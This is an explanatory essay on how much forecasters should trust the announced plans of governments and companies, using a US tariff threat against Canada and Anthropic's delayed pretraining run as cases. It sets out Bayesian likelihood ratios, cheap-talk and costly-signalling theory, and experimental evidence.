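# How much weight forecasters should give to what powerful actors say they will do

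## Statements of intent as evidence for a forecast

For professional forecasters, a forecast is a probability assigned to an event before its outcome can be known. Many important events in politics and business are decisions, and the people who will make them often announce them in advance. Presidents threaten tariffs, parties publish manifestos, and companies name launch dates. These statements are some evidence of what will happen, but presidents also bluff and launch dates slip. Forecasters therefore look at revealed behaviour too, meaning what the actor spends, signs or deploys, and what it did last time. Game theorists, political scientists, historians of intelligence and the organisers of forecasting tournaments have all worked on how to combine statements and behaviour.

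In August 2026, US President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that tariffs on Canadian cars would rise from 25% to 50% on 1 January 2027. By 2 December, he had still not issued an executive order to implement the increase (Percival, *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks*, 2026). Janice Charette, Canada's chief trade negotiator with the United States, told a conference that day, "We have to take seriously everything President Trump says."

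Negotiators are sensible to take threats seriously, because ignoring a real threat does much more harm than preparing for an empty one. A forecaster has the narrower job of estimating how likely a threat is to be carried out. To estimate the probability that a 50% car tariff will take effect on 1 January, for example, a forecaster needs to know how much Trump's announcement should raise that probability.

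### Five kinds of statement

A promise is a commitment to do something the audience wants. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the evaluators had started by November.

A conditional threat is a statement that the actor will do something unless another party gives way. The condition is often unstated. Trump's car tariff had a set date, but he announced it just after trade talks with Canada had broken down, and Canadian officials treat it as avoidable through a deal. This complicates any later count of kept and broken threats. If Canada concedes enough and the tariff never comes, the threat has worked, and it would be odd to count it as broken.

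In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and very expensive stage of building a large AI model, and denied that a security incident was the reason. He said the run would move from November to January, a delay of "at least" six weeks, in a passage StanislavKrym quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Because of the words "at least", January is the earliest start he gave, and a forecaster who treats it as the scheduled date is likely to predict too early a start.

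The last kind is a prediction about oneself, where the speaker forecasts their own conduct or success without promising anything. Canadian officials told Percival that they hoped for a preliminary trade deal within two weeks, perhaps at the summit of G20 leaders in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They know their own side well, but the deal also depends on the Americans. A more unusual example comes from Amodei, who believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and wrote in his essay that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can't easily observe whether the company's belief has changed.

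### Base rates and scores

The usual advice is to set the announcement aside at first and ask how often events of this kind happen, which is the base rate. Thomas Scherer reviewed over a hundred books and articles on prediction for *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, published by fp21, a think tank that works on how governments make foreign policy. He found that training in base rates and comparison classes improves accuracy. In one study of geopolitical forecasts, untrained forecasters beat random guessing by 36%, and forecasters with an hour of training beat it by 41%, a modest gain for little time.

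The hard part is choosing the reference class. For the Canadian tariff, a forecaster might count how often any US president has doubled a tariff on a close ally in a given few-month period, or how often Trump's dated tariff threats have come true. Such doublings are rare. The two rates differ in size and, as the arithmetic below shows, in kind.

The most common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On Kalshi, an exchange where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price of a contract serves as a probability. On 19 October 2026, traders there put a 75% chance on Anthropic officially announcing a public share offering before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes'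 *Kalshi Traders Put Anthropic's 2026 IPO Announcement Odds at 75%* (2026). The shares began trading on 19 November, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so the traders' forecast scored 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. If Anthropic had not announced an offering by the end of the year, the traders' 75% would have scored 0.5625.

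Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, rather than a bolder one. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 75%, reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875, while reporting 95% gives 0.2275.

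A single outcome can't show whether 75% was the right probability, since an event with a true chance of 40% also happens quite often. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can only be measured over many questions. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 75% chance, about three in four of them happen.

### The likelihood ratio

Once the forecaster has a base rate, the announcement comes in through a single number. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the actor will act than if it will not. Bayes' rule, the standard theorem for revising probabilities, then has a simple form:

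odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and an actor who will act is four times as likely to make the statement as one who will not. The statement then raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

The same calculation may be easier to trust in whole cases. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which an actor could do something, and the actor does it in 100 of them. The actor announces it first in 80 of those 100 cases (80%) and makes the same announcement in 180 of the 900 cases where it doesn't act (20%), which gives the ratio of four. Actors therefore carry out 80 of the 260 announcements, or 31%.

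An announcement in this example triples the probability that an actor will act, even though over two-thirds of announcements come to nothing. A journalist going through the record would fairly conclude that these people can't be taken at their word. Silence is also informative, since only 20 of the 740 actors who said nothing went on to act, which is under 3%. An announcement can therefore be informative even when the follow-through rate (the share of such announcements that actors carry out) is low. People who argue about whether to believe a politician often talk past each other on this point.

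If actors are equally likely to make the statement whether or not they will act, the ratio is 1. The odds stay at 1 to 9 and the forecast stays at 10%, however forceful the statement is. If the ratio is below 1, the statement is evidence against the act. This can happen when governments that mean to attack keep quiet to preserve surprise, while governments that want a concession make threats. A ratio of one half would change odds of 1 to 9 to 1 to 18, or about 5%.

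How many points a given ratio is worth depends on the starting place.

| Base rate | After a ratio of ½ | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |

The follow-through rate, meaning the share of Trump's dated tariff threats that came true, is already conditional on a threat having been made. Updating it with a likelihood ratio for the same announcement would count the evidence twice. A forecaster should apply that ratio to the rate at which such tariffs happen whether or not anyone threatens them. One who starts from the follow-through rate should adjust only for how this threat differs from the others, such as the missing executive order.

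Forecasters can hardly ever get the ratio from a clean count like the one above, so they estimate it from the actor's record and from what the actor gives up by making the statement. This is why theorists separate cheap talk, which anyone can send without losing anything, from costly signals, which would make a bluffer lose too much. The ratio also changes with the question. Anthropic's announcement of a delay is strong evidence that the company won't start its next pretraining run before the new year, but it may be very weak evidence that worry about safety slowed the company down. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the company could have published the same announcement with or without a real slowdown, and the ratio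 is close to 1.

Other commenters disagreed. One argued that a sham pause announced so publicly would invite a whistleblower. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work. The second reply is better, because a company gives up more by reassigning staff than by publishing an essay. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, gives a mixed account of its past conduct in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026): sometimes it does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. A record like that supports a ratio above 1, but probably not far above.

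### Why words and deeds part

An announced action can fail to happen because the speaker never meant to carry it out. This is the first explanation people consider, and it is plausible for threats made during a negotiation. It is also the hardest to establish, because a successful bluff looks the same from outside as a sincere threat that worked.

Speakers also change their minds. Trump may have fully intended the car tariff in August. Since then the Republicans have lost both chambers of Congress in an election in which the cost of living was a major concern, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, has talked of an agreement that would have to accommodate Canada. A forecaster can therefore believe that the threat was honest when Trump made it and still doubt the tariff. More time between the statement and the deadline means more chances for this to happen. (Losing a fight with Congress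 or the courts is something else, since there the speaker's wishes stay put.)

Actors may also mean what they say but be prevented from doing it. Trump imposed his "Liberation Day" tariffs on a long list of countries in April 2025, and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2026. He replaced them with stopgap levies of 10%, then in July imposed double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries (ABC News, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*, 2026). In late November Greer was preparing a further round under another trade law (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*, 2026). An obstacle of this kind may delay a determined actor for months without stopping them, so it matters much more for a forecast with a near deadline than for one with a distant deadline. The existing duties on Canadian cars are less exposed to this kind of obstacle because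 they rest on a separate statute, and they were still in force in December.

Stated plans fail more often than one might expect, because several conditions must all hold and their probabilities multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the speaker means it, an 80% chance that a sincere speaker still wants to do it when the time comes, and an 80% chance that a speaker who still wants to do it can. The chance that all three hold is about 51%. The chance that the speaker acts is slightly higher, because a few bluffers also end up acting, perhaps to save face. A forecaster who considers only the speaker's sincerity leaves out the other two factors.

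### Wording and deadlines

One announcement can bear on several questions that deserve different probabilities. Trump announced a 50% tariff on Canadian cars in August, so whether he would announce one is settled. Whether he will sign an order by 31 December is still open. The tariff is less likely to be in effect on 1 January than the order is to be signed by 31 December, because an order can name a later date. A forecast that the tariff will take effect at any time in 2027 should get a higher probability than one that it will be in effect on 1 January.

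The previous round of the same dispute shows how much a few days can change a forecast's score. In July Trump ordered 50% tariffs on Canadian goods, to take effect in 30 days, as Weber reported in *Trump orders 50% tariff on most Canadian goods* (2026). He then moved the deadline back by three days while talks went on, according to ABC News' *Trump's proposed tariffs on Canada hurtle toward deadline amid trade talks* (2026). The talks collapsed, and the tariffs took effect on 22 August. A forecaster who had given 90% to "in effect by 20 August" would have scored 0.81, close to the worst possible. A forecaster with the same reading of Trump who had given 90% to "in effect by 31 August" would have scored 0.01.

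An action can differ from its announcement in scope as well as timing. According to Weber's headline, the order would cover most Canadian goods. ABC7 Chicago's *What to know about Trump's 50% tariffs on Canadian goods* (2026) put the goods expected to be hit by the duties that followed at roughly $20 billion. Percival put the whole trading relationship at $872.3 billion a year.

In October, a year-end prediction market contract on Anthropic's share offering stood at 75%, while a contract on the same offering with a 1 November deadline traded near zero (EconoTimes, *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1*, 2026). The two prices were consistent because the contracts had different deadlines.

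Scherer advises asking only resolvable questions, which have observable criteria and a deadline. Even these can be hard to settle. In June 2026 the United States and Iran both announced an agreement, but traders on another market, Polymarket, kept disputing whether the event they had bet on had happened. The contracts, which had drawn nearly $354 million in trading (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*), required a "permanent peace deal", and critics argued that this one was an interim measure. When the dispute went to a vote, 99% of the voting power backed "yes" (The Block, 2026, *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*). A trader who predicted the diplomacy correctly could still have lost money because of how the word "permanent" was interpreted.

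"Pause" is also ambiguous. On 10 October, Polymarket's traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Seven weeks later, Amodei described a delayed pretraining run in an essay that also called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, yet StanislavKrym's headline called the delay a pause. Anyone forecasting a "pause" has to settle whether the question counts such a delay before deciding how much weight to give Amodei's words.

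## When costless words carry information: the theory

Cheap talk, in economists' strict sense, is communication that is costless, binds no one and cannot be checked by the listener. Most political announcements come close to this, at least on the day they are made.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that costless messages can carry information, though many people conclude they are worthless. Listeners act on what they hear, and a speaker who misleads a listener may suffer from the listener's mistake. In their opening example, a company wants to put a new employee, Sally, into either a demanding job, which suits an able person, or an undemanding one, which suits someone less able. Sally knows her ability and the company doesn't. She gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job if she is able, and 1 from the undemanding job if she isn't. The wrong job gives her 0 either way, so she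 tells the truth and the company believes her.

Farrell and Rabin then change one payoff, so that a less able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better and nobody monitors her work closely. Sally will now claim high ability whatever the truth, so the company learns nothing by asking. The likelihood ratio of "my ability is high" falls from infinity, when a less able Sally never said it, to 1.

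Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007) give two conditions that cheap talk must meet to be informative. Different kinds of speaker must want different things from the listener, and speaker and listener must have some interest in common. A job applicant's "I'm a good worker" fails the first condition, since good and bad workers both want the job. So does a tariff threat from a government that wants the same concession whether or not it would impose the tariff.

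### A speaker who wants to exaggerate a little

Most real speakers fall between the two Sallys. They want the listener to have roughly the right idea, tilted somewhat in their favour. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the model of this situation that economists still start from, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model.

A sender knows some quantity t and sends a message about it to a receiver, who sees only the message and takes an action y. For example, let t be how determined a government is to impose a tariff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be how far a trading partner goes to meet its demands. The partner wants to concede exactly as much as the government's determination warrants, so its loss is (y − t)². The government always wants the partner to concede slightly more, by an amount b, so its loss is (y − t − b)². Both sides know b, which is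 called the sender's bias. Before hearing the message, the partner considers every value of t equally likely.

Complete honesty can't last here. If the partner believed the government's figure, a government at 0.40 with a bias of 0.05 would report 0.45 and get exactly what it wants. If the partner learned to subtract 0.05, the government would add another 0.05, and the figures would soon carry no information.

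A cruder language does better. Suppose the government can only say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some value a. The partner's best action is the midpoint of the lower interval, a/2, after hearing "low" and the midpoint of the upper interval, (a + 1)/2, after hearing "high". A government exactly at the dividing line must find the two actions equally good, or governments on one side of it would want to switch messages. Its ideal action, a + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which gives a = 1/2 − 2b. With b = 0.05, the line falls at 0.40. A government at 0.39 would like the partner to act at 0.44, but it can only get 0.20 by saying "low" or 0.70 by saying "high". It says "low", which is true, because 0.20 is slightly closer to 0.44 and the only exaggeration available would move the partner too far.

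The same reasoning works with more messages. If a(n) is the nth dividing line, each line must satisfy

a(n+1) = 2a(n) − a(n−1) + 4b

This means that every interval is 4b longer than the one below it. A lecture from an autumn 2025 course on MIT OpenCourseWare explains why. If two neighbouring intervals were equally long, a sender at the line between them would always prefer the upper one, because of the bias. To make that sender indifferent, the average of the two actions has to rise by b, so the upper action has to rise by 2b. That action is the midpoint of its interval, so the far end of the interval has to move by 4b.

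For b = 1/20, each interval is 0.2 longer than the last. Three intervals have lengths d, d + 0.2 and d + 0.4. These add up to 1, so 3d + 0.6 = 1 and d is about 0.13. The dividing lines are at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the partner acts at about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Four intervals would need 4d + 1.2 = 1, which makes d negative, so this government can use at most three. N intervals are possible only if b is below 1/(2N(N − 1)). The bias must therefore be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. At 1/4 or above, the sender can convey nothing.

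Three crude words do a lot of work. Without any message the partner's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the three messages it drops to about 0.016, which removes roughly four-fifths of the uncertainty. The government gains too. The partner adjusts for the bias, so on average the government can't push the action upwards, and it also does better when the action follows the truth more closely. Both sides therefore prefer the version with the most intervals. (When Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, they repaired it, and the theorem stands.)

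A forecaster can turn this into likelihood ratios. Suppose the government will impose the tariff only if its determination is above 0.8, so the base rate is 20%, and suppose it has just sent the strongest message available.

| Bias b | Dividing lines | Forecast after the strongest message | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 37.5% | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 29% | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 22% | 1.1 |
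| 0.25 or more | none | 20% | 1 |

In this model a precise figure carries no more information than a vague word. If a government with a bias of 0.05 announced its determination as 0.92, its partner would learn only that its determination was above 0.47, because any government above that level would gain from sending whatever message gets the strongest response. A vague statement can thus be informative when nobody could believe a precise one. Jeremy Stein applied the model to the US Federal Reserve in 1989 and found that its announcements about future policy can be credible but never completely precise.

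The intervals are also shortest at the end the sender wants to avoid. With a bias of 0.05, "low" places the government within a range 0.13 wide, while "high" leaves a range of 0.53. Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight for this reason, which doesn't depend on the speaker's character.

The model makes the strong assumption that everyone knows the size of the bias. A forecaster listening to a trade minister has to guess it, and the table shows how quickly the ratio falls if the guess is too low.

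Speakers with a large bias can still be informative if they compare two things. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to buy one of them and doesn't care which. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and in Wolitzky's example saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a forecaster learns little from a minister who insists that every bill will pass, but may learn more if the minister says which bill will go first. Wolitzky notes that the result may not hold if the seller has even a slight preference between the goods.

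### Why an uninformative equilibrium always exists

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own. Every cheap-talk game has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender says the same thing whatever the truth and the receiver ignores it. The message carries no information, so the receiver has no reason to use it, and since the receiver would ignore any message, the sender can't gain by sending a different one.

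Since babbling is always possible, incentives can show that a statement could be informative but can't prove that it is. A forecaster therefore also needs some evidence of how the particular speaker and audience use words, and the speaker's record is the obvious place to look.

It does not follow that babbling is likely. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd in a case like the first Sally's, where the two parties share a language and she has no reason to lie. In practice, people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A listener may disbelieve "my ability is high" but would normally understand it.

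More formal arguments support the same conclusion. One test rejects an equilibrium if a sender with the lowest possible value would rather confess it than send the message the equilibrium prescribes. Such a confession should be credible, since everybody knows that senders want to exaggerate upwards. With b = 0.05, a government at 0 wants the partner to act at 0.05, and confessing brings the action to 0. The partner acts at 0.50 under babbling and at 0.20 in the two-message equilibrium, so in both cases the government would rather confess. In the three-message equilibrium the partner acts at about 0.07, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so the government prefers the prescribed message and only this equilibrium, the most informative one, passes the test.

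Wolitzky describes two small changes to the model that make equilibria pass this test. In one, the sender may be simply honest and the receiver may be simply credulous, each with a tiny probability. In the other, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Either change works if higher values also lead to higher messages and higher actions. It isn't clear how far either works without that condition.

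Maximum disclosure isn't always the plausible outcome, however. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Her payoff is 2 if the company hires her for the right task and 3 if it hires her as a manager who decides for herself. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before the company hires her, but this requires the company to interpret "I won't tell you" as a coded reference to one of the tasks, which Farrell and Rabin find ludicrous. She will keep quiet, and the company will make her a manager. A refusal to comment can likewise mean very little when the speaker would gain from withholding either answer.

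### Statements about the speaker's own plans

Sally already knows her ability, and talking doesn't change it. A plan is different because the listener's reaction can give the speaker a reason to keep or abandon it. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to statements of intention. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. It is self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out.

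Susan and Roberto want to eat together and are leaving in separate cars. The town has three good restaurants and a poor one at the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. Someone who eats alone gets 0 at a good restaurant and −2 at the station. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." The statement is self-signalling because she wants Roberto to believe it if, and only if, it is true. It is also self-committing because, if she thinks he believes it, she expects to find him there and wants to go. Roberto should believe her, even though the statement is costless. Much routine official information is of this kind. A government that announces the date of a summit it is hosting wants its guests to arrive on that day.

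The prisoner's dilemma gives the opposite result. Susan and Roberto now share a project, and each chooses how hard to work. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Whatever Roberto does, Susan gets one point more by slacking. She wants him to believe "I will put in high effort" whether or not it is true, and his belief gives her no reason to keep her word. The promise therefore fails both tests, and its likelihood ratio is 1. This conclusion assumes that the table's payoffs include everything the players care about. They may not, since Farrell and Rabin mention evidence that people in experiments often behave as if they prefer to cooperate with someone who cooperates.

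The stag hunt is the hard case. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag, which takes two people, and hunting rabbits, which each can do alone.

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

"I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Artemis expects Calliope to believe her and hunt stag, she gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting rabbits. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the message isn't self-signalling. Even if Artemis means to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she gets 8 without competition for the rabbits and 7 with it. Artemis would say the same thing whatever she planned to do, so Calliope should ignore it.

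Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force, but they suspect, without offering a proof, that talk will still help the two hunters cooperate a good deal. The payoffs suggest why both views are reasonable, since a weak signal can be enough to change Calliope's choice only if she already largely trusts Artemis. If p is the chance that Artemis will hunt stag, Calliope expects 9p from hunting stag and 7 + p from hunting rabbits, so she needs p to be above 7/8. If she starts at 50%, she needs a likelihood ratio above 7, which is hard to get from a costless promise. If she starts at 80%, a ratio of only 2 takes her to 89%, which is enough for her to hunt stag.

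Suppose a company tells a competitor, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The statement is self-committing if the two firms will be dealing with each other for years, since each then has a reason to keep the bargain. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output. Competition law nevertheless discourages rivals from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think experimental evidence and common sense support the law.

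Statements from both parties to a deal are stronger evidence when they name the same plan. In the game that economists call the battle of the sexes, a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If both say "opera", each statement reinforces the other, and both will very probably go. If they name different events, the forecaster can't tell where either will go, even if both are sincere. Likewise, in a trade negotiation, one government's hopes of a deal are weaker evidence than matching accounts from both.

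### Speaking to two audiences at once

Public statements reach more than one audience, and *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons 1989) models how this affects their credibility. A sender knows which of two states of the world holds, and each audience wants to choose the action that fits it. In state 1, v1 is the sender's gain when the first audience believes the truth instead of the opposite, and v2 is the same gain in state 2. The sender's corresponding gains from the second audience are w1 and w2. If a value is negative, the sender would profit from deceiving that audience in that state.

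In private, the sender can be credible to the first audience only if v1 and v2 are both at least zero, and to the second only if w1 and w2 are. In public, both audiences hear the same words, so credibility depends only on the sums v1 + w1 and v2 + w2, and neither sum may be negative. Three numerical examples show what can happen.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Sums | Where the sender is credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
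| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | In public only |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | In public, and in private to the first audience |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | −2, −2 | In private to the first audience only |

A firm that faces both bond raters and a trade union can be an example of mutual discipline. It wants the raters to think it is rich and the union to think it is poor, so neither should believe what it says in private. In public, a claim that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other. If a good rating is worth most to a profitable firm, and wage restraint is worth most to one in trouble, the firm does best by telling the truth in public. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that politicians who face both liberal and conservative voters may be in the same position. AI companies address even more audiences at once, including investors, regulators, staff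 and rivals.

Publicity can also destroy credibility, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In their examples, letters of recommendation may be less honest if the subject will read them, and heads of state who had to negotiate in public at a summit might only posture for voters at home. Diplomats sometimes tell each other the truth in private because no other audience is listening.

A speaker may also prefer that nobody learns anything. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a government that plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants residents of both to keep investing in their homes. It could make a credible announcement but has good reason not to. Forecasters therefore can't treat such a government's silence as a sign that it has dropped the project.

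### Paying for credibility

Farrell and Rabin's tests fit threats badly. Someone making a threat wants the target to believe it whether or not it is true, so a threat is never self-signalling. If the target believes it and gives way, there is nothing left to carry out. If the target refuses, whether the speaker carries out the threat depends on whether they want to at that point, which words alone don't change.

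In the 1950s, the United States was threatening nuclear war in response to even minor attacks on its allies, though carrying out the threat would have been suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued at the time that a government could make such a threat credible by leaving itself as little choice as possible about carrying it out. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces this idea through seventy years of political science.

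*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make their stated intentions credible. They can sink costs, which means spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands, which means ensuring that they will be worse off if they back down later. They do this mainly by making threats in public, so that voters will punish a retreat. Political scientists call that punishment the audience cost.

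Suppose a leader who doesn't want to fight would gain 4 if the other side gave way and lose 10 by fighting. If threats are free, this leader should always bluff. If a credible threat requires a mobilisation that costs 5, bluffing leaves the leader worse off even when it is certain to succeed. If the leader instead faces an audience cost of 12 for backing down, a failed bluff will lead to a fight, because losing 10 is better than losing 12, so the bluff has become a real threat. With an audience cost of 6, the leader will back down, so bluffing is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side gives way is above 60%. Opponents who work this out have no reason to give way that often.

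In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. If real crises worked like this, a costly threat would have an enormous likelihood ratio. But real leaders sometimes make costly bluffs, and Fearon treats this as a puzzle that the model leaves open.

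Even a fully credible threat needn't make the threatened act more likely. The chance of the act is the chance that the target refuses, multiplied by the chance that the speaker then follows through. If targets refuse a casual threat 80% of the time and the speaker follows through on 25% of refusals, the act happens in 20% of cases. The result is the same for a hand-tying threat that targets refuse only 25% of the time, if the speaker follows through on 80% of refusals. A forecaster should estimate the two chances separately, since a costly signal makes refusal less likely and follow-through more likely.

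How long a dispute has been public also matters. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which leaders lose more by backing down the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders who don't care enough about the issue therefore back down early. If this is right, a threat that a leader is still repeating in the third month of a crisis is stronger evidence that the leader will act than the same threat on the first day.

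Political scientists disagree about how much this happens, and several have run survey experiments to test whether voters punish leaders who back down. Reiter thinks governments mostly avoid tying their hands over war because they fear being dragged into the wrong one. According to him, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains wording that lets a signatory stay out of a war without breaking the treaty, and leaders who want to look credible prefer to sink costs. If he is right, forecasters should expect few binding threats and check the wording of those that seem binding.

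Leaders also choose when to speak. *Going Private*, a study of US behaviour in international crises between 1946 and 1994, found that when American interests were modest, presidents were less likely to speak publicly about an adversary if they weren't confident of winning a fight. The public threats on record are therefore a selected group, which presidents made partly because they expected to be able to back them up. The study also argues that trying to create audience costs can backfire, because leaders can't fully predict how the public will react.

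Speakers can also lose their reputation by lying. Suppose credibility is worth 1 a year to a leader, and a lie would gain 5 now but destroy that credibility. The leader would gain by lying with four years left in office, but not with ten. The same person may therefore deserve less trust towards the end of a career, and less on questions that will never come up again.

Some people dislike lying, or face legal penalties for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models this middle ground between pure cheap talk and situations in which speakers can hide information but can't lie. Suppose the biased government also loses k times the square of the gap between its message and the truth. If the scale has no upper limit, the government exaggerates by b/k in equilibrium. The partner knows this, subtracts b/k and learns the truth. With a bias of 0.05 and k = 1/2, every government overstates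 its determination by 0.10 and nobody is deceived. Similarly, if a company's products always ship six months late, its announced dates can be as useful to a forecaster as a punctual company's. If k is very small and the scale has an upper limit, speakers exaggerate so much that many different ones send the same top message, and the forecaster can no longer tell them apart.

### Round prices on eBay

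It is hard to test whether costless messages inform anyone in real markets, because researchers rarely know what the speaker knew. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) came close by studying eBay, where sellers can post a price and also invite offers below it. They suspected that some sellers use round prices to signal that they will take less.

A seller can ask for a round $200 about as easily as $198 or $203. Some sellers want to signal weakness because they are impatient. They will accept less in order to sell quickly, and they gain by letting buyers know it, while patient sellers hold out for a good price. This difference in what sellers want satisfies Sobel's first condition, which would fail if they cared only about price.

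Backus and colleagues studied 10.5 million listings of collectibles such as coins, stamps and toys, with asking prices between $50 and $550, from June 2012 to May 2013. About 5% had prices at exact multiples of $100. These items drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. The theory requires this trade-off, because no seller would use a signal that brought only lower offers. Sellers who asked for round prices were also more likely to accept a given offer, so the signal was accurate. Buyers were more likely to click on these listings, which suggests that they understood the signal.

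Goods with round prices might just be worse, in ways that buyers can see and the data don't record. To account for this, Backus and colleagues used items that British sellers had listed in pounds and that also appeared on the American site, where eBay converted the price into dollars. For an item with a round price in pounds, American buyers saw an odd-looking price in dollars. Comparing the two groups of buyers showed that roundness itself affected their behaviour.

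In the eBay data, items with round asking prices sell for less but are more likely to sell. This explains why experienced sellers keep using round prices, which consumer psychologists had treated as a mistake that skilled negotiators should avoid. In Illinois, homes with round asking prices also sold for less than those with nearby precise ones, but the data were too limited to repeat the other tests.

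This is good evidence that costless messages can carry information between strangers with partly opposed interests. Presidents and ministers are in a very different position from coin dealers, though, and there is no dataset of ten million comparable tariff disputes to analyse. The closest political equivalent of a round price is a hint that a government would settle for less, which it sends only if it wants a deal soon. A threat is closer to a seller's claim that he won't accept a penny less than forty-two dollars, which any seller would make if buyers believed it.

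## Experiments on promises, lies and backing down

The models in the last section mostly assume that speakers lie whenever lying benefits them and that listeners know this. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying people to play the games. Political scientists have used surveys to find out whether voters punish leaders who back down.

### Senders who tell more truth than theory predicts

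Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play a version of the Crawford–Sobel game. A computer paired the students anonymously and never paired the same two twice. The sender saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to the receiver, who saw only the message and chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the true number, while senders earned most if receivers chose a number above it by a fixed amount, the bias, which both players knew. Average pay ranged from about $10 to $32 a session, plus a $5 fee.

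The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium the theory allows. A correlation of 1 means two things move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Sender's bias | Truth and message: theory | Truth and message: observed | Message and action: theory | Message and action: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
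| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias except the smallest, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than the theory predicts.

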